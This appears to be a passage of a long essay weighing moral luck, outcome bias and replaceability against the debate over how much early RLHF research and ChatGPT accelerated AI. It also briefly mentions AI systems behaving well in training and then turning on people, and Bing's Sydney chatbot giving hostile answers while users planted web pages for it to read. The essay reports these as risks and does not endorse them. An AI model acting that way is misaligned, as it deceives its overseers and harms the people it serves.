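The philosopher Thomas Nagel, replying to Williams in 1976, argued that people do not keep the two kinds of judgement apart. Most people think it unfair to blame someone for what he could not control. But if the lorry driver had put off having his brakes checked, and then could not stop when a child ran out, he would blame himself for the death, and so would everyone else. Another driver who neglected his brakes just as badly, but had no child run out in front of him, would have only a minor lapse to regret, even though neither man controlled whether there was a child in the road. Nagel thought this was a real conflict in how people judge each other, and he did not claim to have resolved it.

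One answer, defended by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, is that the two drivers are equally to blame, but one is to blame for more. Both neglected their brakes, and one also caused a death by doing so. If that is right, a researcher who was careless in 2017 was just as careless whether or not ChatGPT followed. The race adds to what he is to blame for, but it doesn't make him blameworthy if he was not careless.

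Williams claimed that some choices can be justified only by how they turn out. His example is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children to live on a Pacific island, where he hopes to become a great artist. He cannot know whether he has the gift until he has tried. Williams thinks only success could justify him, so when he leaves, nobody can say whether he is justified. Failure would show that he was wrong if he painted for years and the pictures were bad, but not if he injured his hand on the voyage and never painted again, because then he would never find out whether he had the gift. Even if his pictures are masterpieces, his family may still have a complaint against him.

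The natural reply is that Gauguin could estimate his chances. Someone whose early pictures impress other painters is more likely to succeed than someone who has never finished a picture. Williams is right that people attempting something new have poor grounds for such an estimate, but poor grounds are better than none. If Gauguin had none, that would be a reason not to stake his children's welfare on his painting.

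A defender of RLHF might borrow Williams's idea and say that only the outcome can show whether the work was justified, and that it will have been if the method leads to AI that people can supervise. But Christiano, Leike and Irving meant RLHF as a first step, so if the later steps never work, that failure will count against their decision as bad paintings would have counted against Gauguin's. They also took a risk on behalf of far more people than one family. People who had no say in a gamble and may lose by it are entitled to ask what grounds there were for it at the time, and waiting for the outcome does not answer that question.

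### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Even people who accept all this find it hard to ignore how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Counting only years of life, this is a good bet, since a 92 percent chance of 15 more years averages out to about 14 years, compared with 10 without the operation.

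The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their result, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect. The effect was smaller, at 0.48, when the patient made the choice himself. Baron and Hershey ran four more studies, some on gambles for money, and found that people also thought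 better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, none of whom rated both versions of a case. It found a clear outcome bias, even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

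Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it had seemed. In the 1975 experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff gave people a description of an event with several possible endings. He told some of them how it had ended and asked what probability they would have given that ending if they had not known. They gave higher figures than people who had not been told. Knowing the ending also changed which facts they thought had mattered, and they were largely unaware of its influence.

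The two errors reinforce each other when people judge old research. Someone who knows about ChatGPT will tend to think its success was easier to predict in 2017 than it was, and will also judge the researchers more harshly because of the result. The errors can also flatter people. If AI goes well, many will credit the inventors of RLHF with foresight they may not have had. Marks wrote in his comment on Ngo's essay that Christiano's arguments for the work "mostly look solid in retrospect", but the experiments give reason for caution about judgments made in retrospect.

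Outcomes still matter. As Baron and Hershey point out, a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Outsiders were not in OpenAI's meetings, so the race that followed ChatGPT is some evidence that people there overlooked or ignored a danger. This evidence should count for less as outsiders learn more from documents and memories about what those people knew. Results can also improve estimates of the odds for later decisions. If Anna had not known what was in the bag, drawing a black ball would have taught her something about it. Alignment researchers have now seen one of their methods help sell a product on a huge scale, so anyone who develops a similar method today has better evidence than Christiano had.

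### What people foresaw between 2017 and 2020

Christiano has since said that in 2015 he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well in training and then turn on people too quickly for them to respond. But he thought many possible remedies would also rely on learning from expensive human evaluations. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start fixing those problems.

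He wrote this account after ChatGPT came out, so hindsight may have biased it. But he first posted about the idea in 2015, and the 2017 paper gave the mismatch between human values and AI objectives as one of its reasons, so he did not invent the main argument afterwards. The commercial prospects also did not look strong at first. By his account, he and Radford tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, and the results were not promising enough to justify scaling it up.

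Few people warned in public that safety work might speed up AI. In *What just happened?*, Ngo looks for discussions from before ChatGPT of whether the field should challenge the AI companies, and finds four. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Ben Hoffman criticised OpenAI or the field's support for it, the researcher Adam Shimi wrote another post, and Hilton partly defended the company. So there were warnings, but they were mostly about companies rather than RLHF. Ngo recently found that he had voted strongly against Shimi's post when he first read it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he is now horrified that he did this.

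Other people kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became widespread. He understands that she did not publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI. A commenter on the essay says he pushed hard for EleutherAI, an open research group, to keep quiet about the same technique. He is no longer sure this made any difference or that he would do it again.

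The clearest evidence of foresight comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded under a different name. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall.

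Soares explained the worry by comparing two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, which keeps track of errors but does not make computers faster. If insights about alignment are like that, MIRI should share them as widely as possible. But they might be more like probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats on its own but was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight one had, because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore treated many ideas near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless."

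Soares had other reasons for secrecy too. Researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings because they did not have to check whether each idea was dangerous. MIRI also wanted to avoid spending time explaining half-finished work. Soares expected the policy to lose MIRI some recruits, funding and useful outside criticism. MIRI was willing to accept these losses, so it was probably sincere about at least some of its fears.

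Even so, the policy is weaker evidence against RLHF than it first appears. Soares was writing about MIRI's own theoretical work, which aimed at a clearer understanding of intelligence and new foundations for AI. He thought MIRI's insights were less likely to speed up AI progress if existing methods were already close to human-level AI. In a footnote, he also praised Christiano, a leading inventor of RLHF who was then at OpenAI, as a top-tier researcher working directly on the core problems, and said he wanted more such work. Soares may have had Christiano's theories in mind rather than RLHF, but he gave this praise after thinking carefully about how alignment research could advance capabilities.

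### What Yudkowsky approved of

Yudkowsky's reaction to a later paper matters because he was the field's best-known pessimist. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano followed up the study by Ziegler and colleagues by training models to summarise Reddit posts. The team also tested what happened as they trained a model harder to score well with the reward model. At first people liked the summaries better, but beyond a certain point they liked them less, even though the reward model kept predicting improvement. The leash from the earlier study could keep the training short of that point.

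A commenter on *What just happened?* said that Yudkowsky had very much liked "the RLHF paper". Another commenter corrected this, saying that he had praised the summarisation paper, not the original one, and had particularly liked how the team dealt with training a model too hard. Yudkowsky then explained that he was happy the team had realised "this breaks down if you load it too much" and had measured how much, which he called unprecedented at the time.

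He therefore approved of researchers who looked for the point where their own method failed. Someone can admire such a test without wanting anyone to use the method. He could also have been happy about RLHF as a whole, as the correcting commenter allowed, but his explanation leaves that open. Still, his praise shows that a leading critic saw real safety research in the paper, which makes it harder to believe that any sensible person would have seen mainly a danger.

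Ngo called Yudkowsky's reaction surprising and useful. He said it maybe moved him a bit from thinking that the work "went badly in a predictable way" towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He added that he and Yudkowsky have different ideas of what good science is. His concession is small and tentative, and it concerns the early work on RLHF, not the launch of ChatGPT or the other things companies did in the name of safety.

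### Whether they should have looked harder

If Anna's bag had been open on the table and she had put her hand in without counting the balls, she could not excuse herself by saying she had assumed there was only one black one. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford made the same point with a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unsound, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and Clifford blames him for the deaths even though he sincerely believed it was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

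So ignorance excuses only people who made a reasonable effort to find out. But what they would have found also matters. If Anna had looked and counted nine red balls, she would have played anyway, so her carelessness would have made no difference.

A careful inquiry in 2017 would probably have supported going ahead with the RLHF research. The researchers already expected the method to be widely useful, and said so. But their language prototype was weak, many colleagues thought the whole approach impractical, and the available warnings were about OpenAI in general. If they had asked MIRI, they might have heard that consequences are hard to foresee. That difficulty is a reason for care and doesn't excuse researchers, but it isn't a reason to stop all research. Even MIRI didn't think it could keep its work secret until it had less need of publicity and money.

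Some of them also had private reasons to expect more progress than outsiders did. According to Ngo, Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document around 2018 arguing that existing methods would go very far with enough computing power. Ngo also recalls a 2019 talk in which Leike, then at DeepMind, argued that human-level AI might be about six years away. People who believed this had to expect that a way of making large models follow instructions would be valuable. Christiano had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, which, as Ngo points out, implies that early progress compounds. People who held such views cannot be judged by what the average researcher believed at the time.

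By 2020 the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI had built GPT-3. In Christiano's account, his team had polished the summarisation work until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members had started using it that way. The team could have asked those colleagues whether this would bring in customers. They could not have known how popular ChatGPT would be, but they could have written down a rough guess at the acceleration, and what they hoped to gain in return, before deciding how much to publish and whether to help with products. The guess might have been far too low, and they might well have gone ahead. But if they never made one, their case for the later work is weaker than for the 2017 paper.

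## Estimating how much a contribution sped up AI

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if a person had acted otherwise. A lifeguard who pulls a drowning man out of the sea saves his life if nobody else is near, but only spares him a few seconds in the water if a second lifeguard is a few strokes behind her. She rescues him in both cases, so anyone estimating her impact has to guess what would have happened without her.

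Most discoveries are like the rescue with two lifeguards, because someone else would have made them eventually. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2020 that others would have proved in 2023, the world gets it three years early. Similarly, few people think that RLHF would never have been discovered without its inventors, so their impact was to bring it forward. Acceleration is how much sooner more capable AI arrives because of a contribution, and it may be much less than how much sooner the discovery itself was made. If a training method arrives two years early but the field is mainly short of chips and money, powerful AI may arrive only a week or two early.

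In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments, and the two exchanged numerical estimates of how much the work had sped up AI.

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. By the commenter's reasoning, he said, scaling up language models would make no difference either, since somebody else would have done it. He thinks that in most of science and engineering, the main effect of any work is to make things happen sooner.

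He is right, and the point applies to harms as well as benefits. A researcher who claims credit for two extra years of safety work on a method has to accept that industry also had access to it two years early. That matters less if industry had no use for it yet, which is roughly Christiano's position. He says his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that someone would have done it later, when it was.

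### Christiano's case for a small effect

In January 2023, Christiano thought RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue. Training a model to imitate good answers, as in the first step of InstructGPT, worked nearly as well, and companies could fix many obvious faults with cruder tricks. Over time, he expected RLHF to matter more, but he also expected other people to have more reason to develop it.

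Christiano also argued that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, and that each extra person adds less when many people are working on a problem. He therefore expected the incidental progress from safety research to be a small part of the total. The commenter with the dilemma objected that most machine-learning researchers aren't trying to build human-level AI either, and that capabilities are far easier to advance than alignment. Christiano answered that if capabilities are easy to advance, they are easy for everyone to advance, so safety researchers' share of the progress stays about the same.

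An average over all safety research is a sensible place to start, but it can't settle much about RLHF, the field's most successful product, because contributions to a field are very unequal. People argue about RLHF, and not about the hundreds of safety papers that nobody in industry read, because it looks like an exception. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation, but he thought most people who made the argument against RLHF had not looked at the details realistically.

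He also said that RLHF does not seem to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous, and that it speeds up progress only indirectly, by making systems more useful. He considered it unwise to try to delay AI by avoiding work that makes it better at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that paying tax stays painful and the public turns against new taxes. That might suit someone who simply wants lower taxes, but it would probably not reduce the harm that taxes do. The comparison addresses whether anyone should try to slow AI down in this way, but does not settle how much RLHF sped it up.

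Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote with figures he called wild guesses. He thought his part in RLHF and in OpenAI's early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two guesses are consistent, since three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. He added that this is in some sense a big acceleration, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant.

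### Habryka's objection

Habryka said he was very confused that Christiano could call RLHF unimportant to revenue just after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, raised OpenAI's valuation, and led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of that effect to RLHF.

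Habryka also complained that he had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, while Christiano, as he remembered it, had thought an effect as large as ChatGPT's was unlikely. He recalled Christiano reasoning that if RLHF really were removing such an obstacle, more people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka allowed that he might be misremembering.

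If he remembered correctly, the argument was like that of an economist who walks past a banknote on the pavement, reasoning that someone would already have picked it up if it were real. That reasoning often works in a crowded market, but few companies had yet tried to sell a language model to the public.

Christiano disagreed that RLHF was the main difference. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were mostly for software developers, and had made it very easy to try. The underlying models had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and most people had not noticed how good even GPT-3 was, so the news spread fast when they finally tried one. He thought people could reasonably call the launch a very destructive decision by OpenAI, but he believed the effect would have been very similar if the company had trained ChatGPT by supervised learning on good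 dialogues instead of RLHF.

Habryka said the rest of their disagreement probably depended on this last claim. He argued that RLHF can train a model for a much wider range of tasks. He thought writing enough good dialogues would have taken far more work and given OpenAI less control, especially over whether the model said anything offensive, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI had almost certainly used written dialogues as well, that dialogues specify the wanted behaviour in finer detail, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. He conceded that supervised training works less well, so they disagreed about how much worse it was and whether the public would have noticed.

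### What the models showed

Comparing two of OpenAI's models comes close to testing how much reinforcement learning added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on written demonstrations and on model answers that human reviewers had rated highly. For text-davinci-003, released only days before ChatGPT, it added reinforcement learning against a reward model, as in InstructGPT. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons which suggested that the later model was only modestly better.

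The comparison could overstate or understate the value of RLHF. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so text-davinci-003 may also have had better data, which would make RLHF look more useful than it was. But text-davinci-002 had learned from answers that people had rated, so it already had some of the benefit of human feedback. The gap between the two models is therefore a better guide to the value of the reinforcement-learning step than to the value of human feedback as a whole.

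One commenter found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small, informal Turing tests, then tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt that it was much better at dialogue. This commenter admitted that they may have worded the earlier prompts badly. Another commenter, who also hadn't run a proper experiment, thought a journalist or investor would have found a model with imitation training and some clever prompting about as exciting as one with RLHF.

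Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. A third commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a product largely based on the bad ones. Someone objected that this depends on the use, because a person who asks for five answers and picks the best does not much care about the worst. That is true of a user working alone, but a company also has to consider the user who publishes the worst answer. A modest average gain could therefore have made a large difference to whether OpenAI was willing to launch.

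In *What just happened?*, Ngo sides with Habryka and gives weight to the labelers' preference for a small InstructGPT over the much larger GPT-3. But that result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF rather than imitation, and given Barnes's doubts about it, it is a poor guide to sales. It suggests that the three training steps together were worth a great deal of money, because a model more than a hundred times smaller costs much less to run. A company would want the method even if customers were half as impressed as the labelers.

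Habryka thought he had found better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, in its search engine, Bing. Sydney gave hostile and erratic answers. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and Habryka concluded that Sydney showed what the next best method would produce. He called the result economically unviable, which would mean that chatbots needed RLHF to become viable products.

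Another commenter also accepted Gwern's account but concluded from it that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, for example, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, had not, although both lacked RLHF. Sydney was also vulnerable in a way ChatGPT was not, because it could read search results and users were planting web pages for it to find. Habryka thought bad data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

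Ngo now states as fact that Sydney "wasn't trained with RLHF", but in the exchange he cites, this was Gwern's guess about another company's methods. Sydney is one chatbot, with an uncertain history and an extra way to go wrong, so it should change the estimate only a little.

Later statements favour Habryka somewhat more. Hassabis said that DeepMind had needed RLHF to build a real chatbot because the raw networks "were not that compelling to talk to", but this again compares RLHF with no further training at all. Anthropic's early finding that ranked preferences worked much better than imitation is more relevant. By late 2023 RLHF was a standard part of training the leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude, and companies would probably not have kept a complicated extra stage if imitation had worked nearly as well. But Christiano had expected RLHF to become more important with time, and its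 use in 2023 does not prove that ChatGPT would have flopped without it in 2022.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He doubted that the reception of ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much. He also listed other influences on investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising success of the network design behind language models. He said that if each of them got as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, their effects would add up to far more than the total variation to be explained.

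Habryka said he meant investment in AI generally, including Google's internal spending. He guessed that the total for 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside large ones. He also guessed that the total varies by about 50 percent from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on which products take off. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of that amount. He thought that was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

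Another commenter thought the total was much too high and guessed $50 billion for the large companies together. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, with salaries of $300,000 and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have about 55,000 of its 100,000 to 200,000 employees working on AI. But Habryka had justified his $10 billion as a share of the total, so a smaller total would reduce both figures and leave the percentage about the same.

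Christiano also made a point in Habryka's favour. If 100 people each toss a coin, and each toss either adds $10 billion to investment or takes $10 billion away, the total will typically move by about $100 billion rather than $1,000 billion, because most of the gains and losses cancel out. In the same way, many separate causes can each have a $10 billion effect in a field where the yearly total varies by only $100 billion, so Habryka's figure is arithmetically possible.

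Christiano said he was probably happy to agree once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting. An extra $10 billion on $200 billion to $500 billion is a rise of 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that a rise of that size in total investment could bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

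Neither man gave a formula, but a simple illustration shows how a percentage turns into weeks. Assume that powerful AI arrives when the yearly inputs to AI research reach a certain level, and that inputs double every T years, so that at time t they are

I(t) = I₀ × 2^(t/T).

Now raise inputs by a fraction f, and suppose the rise lasts. Inputs reach every later level sooner by the time it would have taken them to grow by f on their own. Calling that time s, 2^(s/T) = 1 + f, and so

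s = T × ln(1 + f) / ln 2.

A field that doubles every year grows by 2 percent in about ten days, so a lasting 2 percent gain puts it about ten days ahead. The table gives the speed-up in weeks for several values.

| Lasting rise in inputs | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
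| 25% | 8.4 | 16.8 | 33.6 |

If money doubles every year, Habryka's 2 to 5 percent is a speed-up of between one and a half and four weeks. Christiano guessed lower, at one or two weeks, and said this depended on several things, including diminishing returns and how much of the growth would have happened regardless. One way to get near his figure is to assume that better chips and algorithms also double what each dollar achieves every year. Effective inputs then double every six months, which halves the speed-up to roughly one to two weeks.

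A rise in spending that lasts only one year speeds up AI less than a lasting one. When spending doubles every year, one year's spending about equals that of all earlier years together, so spending 5 percent more in one year adds 2.5 percent to the total so far. If progress depends on that total, the field ends the year about 13 days ahead of where it would have been. As later spending adds to the total, the extra money becomes a smaller share of it, and two years later the lead is about three days.

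Habryka counted the money that followed ChatGPT three to five times over, because he expected much of it to go directly towards human-level AI, while a lot of other AI spending goes on ordinary applications. He said he was hugely uncertain about the multiplier. Applying it to 2 to 5 percent gives 6 to 25 percent, which the formula converts to about 4 to 17 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

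His figure was also an average that included a small chance of a very large effect on the race between companies. For example, if there were a 90 percent chance that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by three weeks and a 10 percent chance that it did so by a year, the average would be about eight weeks, even though three weeks is far more likely. Two people could therefore agree about what probably happened and still give very different averages. Habryka remarked that his estimate was not enormously far from Christiano's.

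### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the number of companies in the race. Habryka worried more about that number than about the speed-up alone. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and that regulation would be much harder once both were fully committed. One reply was that large companies often welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that a sudden wave of disruptive products might make the public demand regulation. So new entrants could make a given speed-up more or less dangerous. They could also lengthen it, because a company that joins the race keeps spending for years.

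Compounding also changes the result. The effect of a one-year burst of money fades because later spending dwarfs it, but it fades less if better models attract more money or help researchers build the next ones. If the speed of progress depends only on how advanced the field already is, a field that is a week ahead today will reach every later stage a week early. The gap in ability on any given date will grow as progress speeds up, because the field then advances further in a week. Ngo is therefore right that early contributions can compound, but compounding alone does not turn a one-week lead into a lead of several weeks.

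By 2025 investment had gone far beyond the sums that Habryka and Christiano discussed. *What just happened?* cites findings that AI investment made up 39 percent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of that year, and that five technology companies were spending more on capital goods than the whole world was investing in oil and gas production. The size of the boom doesn't show how much of it ChatGPT caused. If ChatGPT caused much of it, even Habryka's estimate was too low, but if the boom was coming anyway, ChatGPT only made it start earlier.

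Christiano attributed his disagreement with Habryka partly to temperament, saying that he tends to think fundamentals matter more and Habryka tends to see events as more contingent. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have made people realize this without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most about fifteen weeks. It would have brought powerful AI forward by less, because OpenAI and its closest competitors were already training large models and did not need public attention to continue.

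This limit is uncertain. Without the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 mainly to developers, and most people might have kept ignoring it for another year. Still, the boom has now lasted almost four years, through many changes of product. Steady improvement in the models explains that better than a single launch does, so Christiano was probably closer to the truth on this point.

### RLHF's share of the effect

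All the figures from the $10 billion to the 16 weeks concern ChatGPT. Estimating RLHF's share requires judging how much smaller ChatGPT's effect would have been if OpenAI had trained it without reinforcement learning. Habryka thought RLHF accounted for at least half of the effect, which on his figures is at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar without RLHF, which leaves it only a small part of his one to four weeks. His "few days" is a separate estimate that covers only his own contribution but includes his work on early language models.

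Shares of this kind can mislead. If it takes three people to lift a piano, it stays on the floor when any one of them is missing, so each of the three made the whole difference. ChatGPT may likewise have needed a much better model than GPT-3, a free and simple web page, and training that kept it from embarrassing OpenAI. Habryka could then be right that it would have failed without RLHF, and Christiano could be right that it would have failed without the web page. Counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to 100 percent, so a long list of other causes does not show that RLHF did little. RLHF did little only if ChatGPT would have succeeded nearly as well without it but with everything else in place.

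The best evidence on what would have happened without RLHF is the comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which suggests that users would have got a somewhat worse chatbot. We can only guess whether OpenAI would still have released it and whether it would have spread as quickly. A reasonable estimate might be that RLHF's part in the ChatGPT boom sped up AI by between a few days and about two months. The upper end requires both Habryka's multiplier and his view of Sydney, and the evidence for each is weak. The range also doesn't account for the possibility that another team would have supplied the method in time.

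Christiano and Habryka both pointed to other work as more important than RLHF. Christiano said the big argument for negative impact came from safety-minded people helping to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff". Habryka guessed the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more for investment than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If they are right, a researcher who worked on both GPT-3 and RLHF should worry more about helping to make the model bigger than about training it to follow instructions.

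## Whether someone else would have done it anyway

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In May 2023, soon after he left Google, The New York Times (2023) reported that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Fortune (2023) explained that his regret was about misuse, and that he found it hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using AI for bad things.

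The excuse depends on replaceability, which is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, as well and as soon, if this person had not. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If I had refused, someone else would have done the same work, as well and as soon.
2. So refusing would not have prevented any of the harm.
3. Doing something harmful is wrong only if refusing would have prevented some of the harm.
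4. So I did nothing wrong.

People still deciding whether to take a job often go further and conclude that they ought to take it. They reason that refusing would prevent nothing, and that the job pays well or that they would do it more carefully than whoever would otherwise do it.

Hinton's career only partly supports the claim that someone else would have done his work. In 1986 he and two colleagues made backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, famous, but several other researchers had worked it out independently. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but a group in Switzerland had already won smaller contests with similar networks. Other people were close behind him both times. However, Hinton kept working on neural networks for decades after most computer scientists had given up on them. Without him and the few others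 who did the same, his rivals might have had much less to build on.

### George and the keener rival

Williams, who introduced agent-regret, also invented the best-known test of this argument. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) he describes George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. Poor health rules out many jobs for him. His wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will still be there and the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would push the research along faster. He admits that he is making the offer partly because the rival's zeal alarms him.

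A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will tell George to take the job. Suppose the rival's work would eventually kill 90 people and George's slower work 60. If George refuses, 30 more people die, his children are worse off, and only the rival gains.

Williams thought this answer was wrong. He held that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, rather than for what other people do, and he connected this idea with integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he has built his life around. The consequentialist treats it as a feeling to be weighed against the other harms and benefits, and tells him to set it aside because of what a stranger plans to do. George's duty to help make the weapons even becomes stronger if his rival is keener on them. If George always has to set his convictions aside in this way, his actions will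 depend more on other people's plans than on anything he believes.

The 30 people might object that George is putting his conscience ahead of their lives. Williams could answer that the rival and whoever used the weapons would have killed them, while George would only have failed to prevent it. The two sides disagree about whether a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Few people hold either view without exception. Most would forgive George for refusing if 30 people died as a result, but fewer would if a million did.

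The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the same excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People often confuse the claim that someone else will do it with the claim that one's own part is too small to matter, and Glover separated the two. To test the second claim, he imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover thought that "it makes no difference" was sometimes a good argument, but much less often than people suppose.

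Williams also made George's choice simpler than any real one by stipulating the facts. A real George would have only the older man's word about the rival, and the older man wants him to accept. He would also have to stay slow, because he would save nobody if he did the work as well as the rival. But if he did it noticeably worse, the laboratory might replace him with someone like the rival anyway. He could also become keener after five years among people who believed in the work. A safety researcher at an AI company is better placed, because an employer may value careful work but has no reason to value slow work. But the researcher's careful work has to make the product safer by more than it helps the company to sell it.

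### Half a replacement

Replaceability applies to good jobs as well as bad ones. In "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that someone who wants to do good should consider taking a well-paid job and giving much of the money away. If she turns down a job at a charity, the charity will probably hire someone nearly as good, so she would have added only the difference between them. A bank would also hire someone else and do about the same harm, but that person would probably give away much less. Most of the money she donates would therefore not have been donated without her.

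This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it can suggest that employers always find a full replacement. They usually don't. When a worker leaves a trade, employers have to pay slightly more to fill the gap. Higher pay draws some new people in and leads employers to hire fewer. In the standard economic model, the fraction of a job that disappears when one worker withdraws is

d / (d + s),

where d measures how strongly employers cut hiring when pay rises, and s measures how strongly workers respond to higher pay. If the two are equal, George's refusal removes half a weapons chemist. If d is 1.5 and s is 0.5, because few people have the training, it removes three quarters of one. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill helped to found, later said that it had made too much of replaceability.

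Counterfactual impact works differently for a new method than for a job, because only one team has to publish the method. Hiring half a researcher fewer therefore delays the whole of RLHF, both its benefits and its harms.

A commenter on *What just happened?* complains that it takes "a kind of accounting fraud" to conclude that speeding AI up makes it safer, because people have to take credit for the good effects of their work and treat the bad ones as inevitable. Someone replied that this kind of accounting can support either side, since even a laboratory that refused to race would have to keep up with the best models to influence safety. That may be true, but it is an argument for taking part and does not explain why benefits and harms should be counted differently.

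Habryka recalls that in the two years before ChatGPT, people who worked on RLHF told him the work might well not happen without them. If they were right, they caused the acceleration as well as the benefits.

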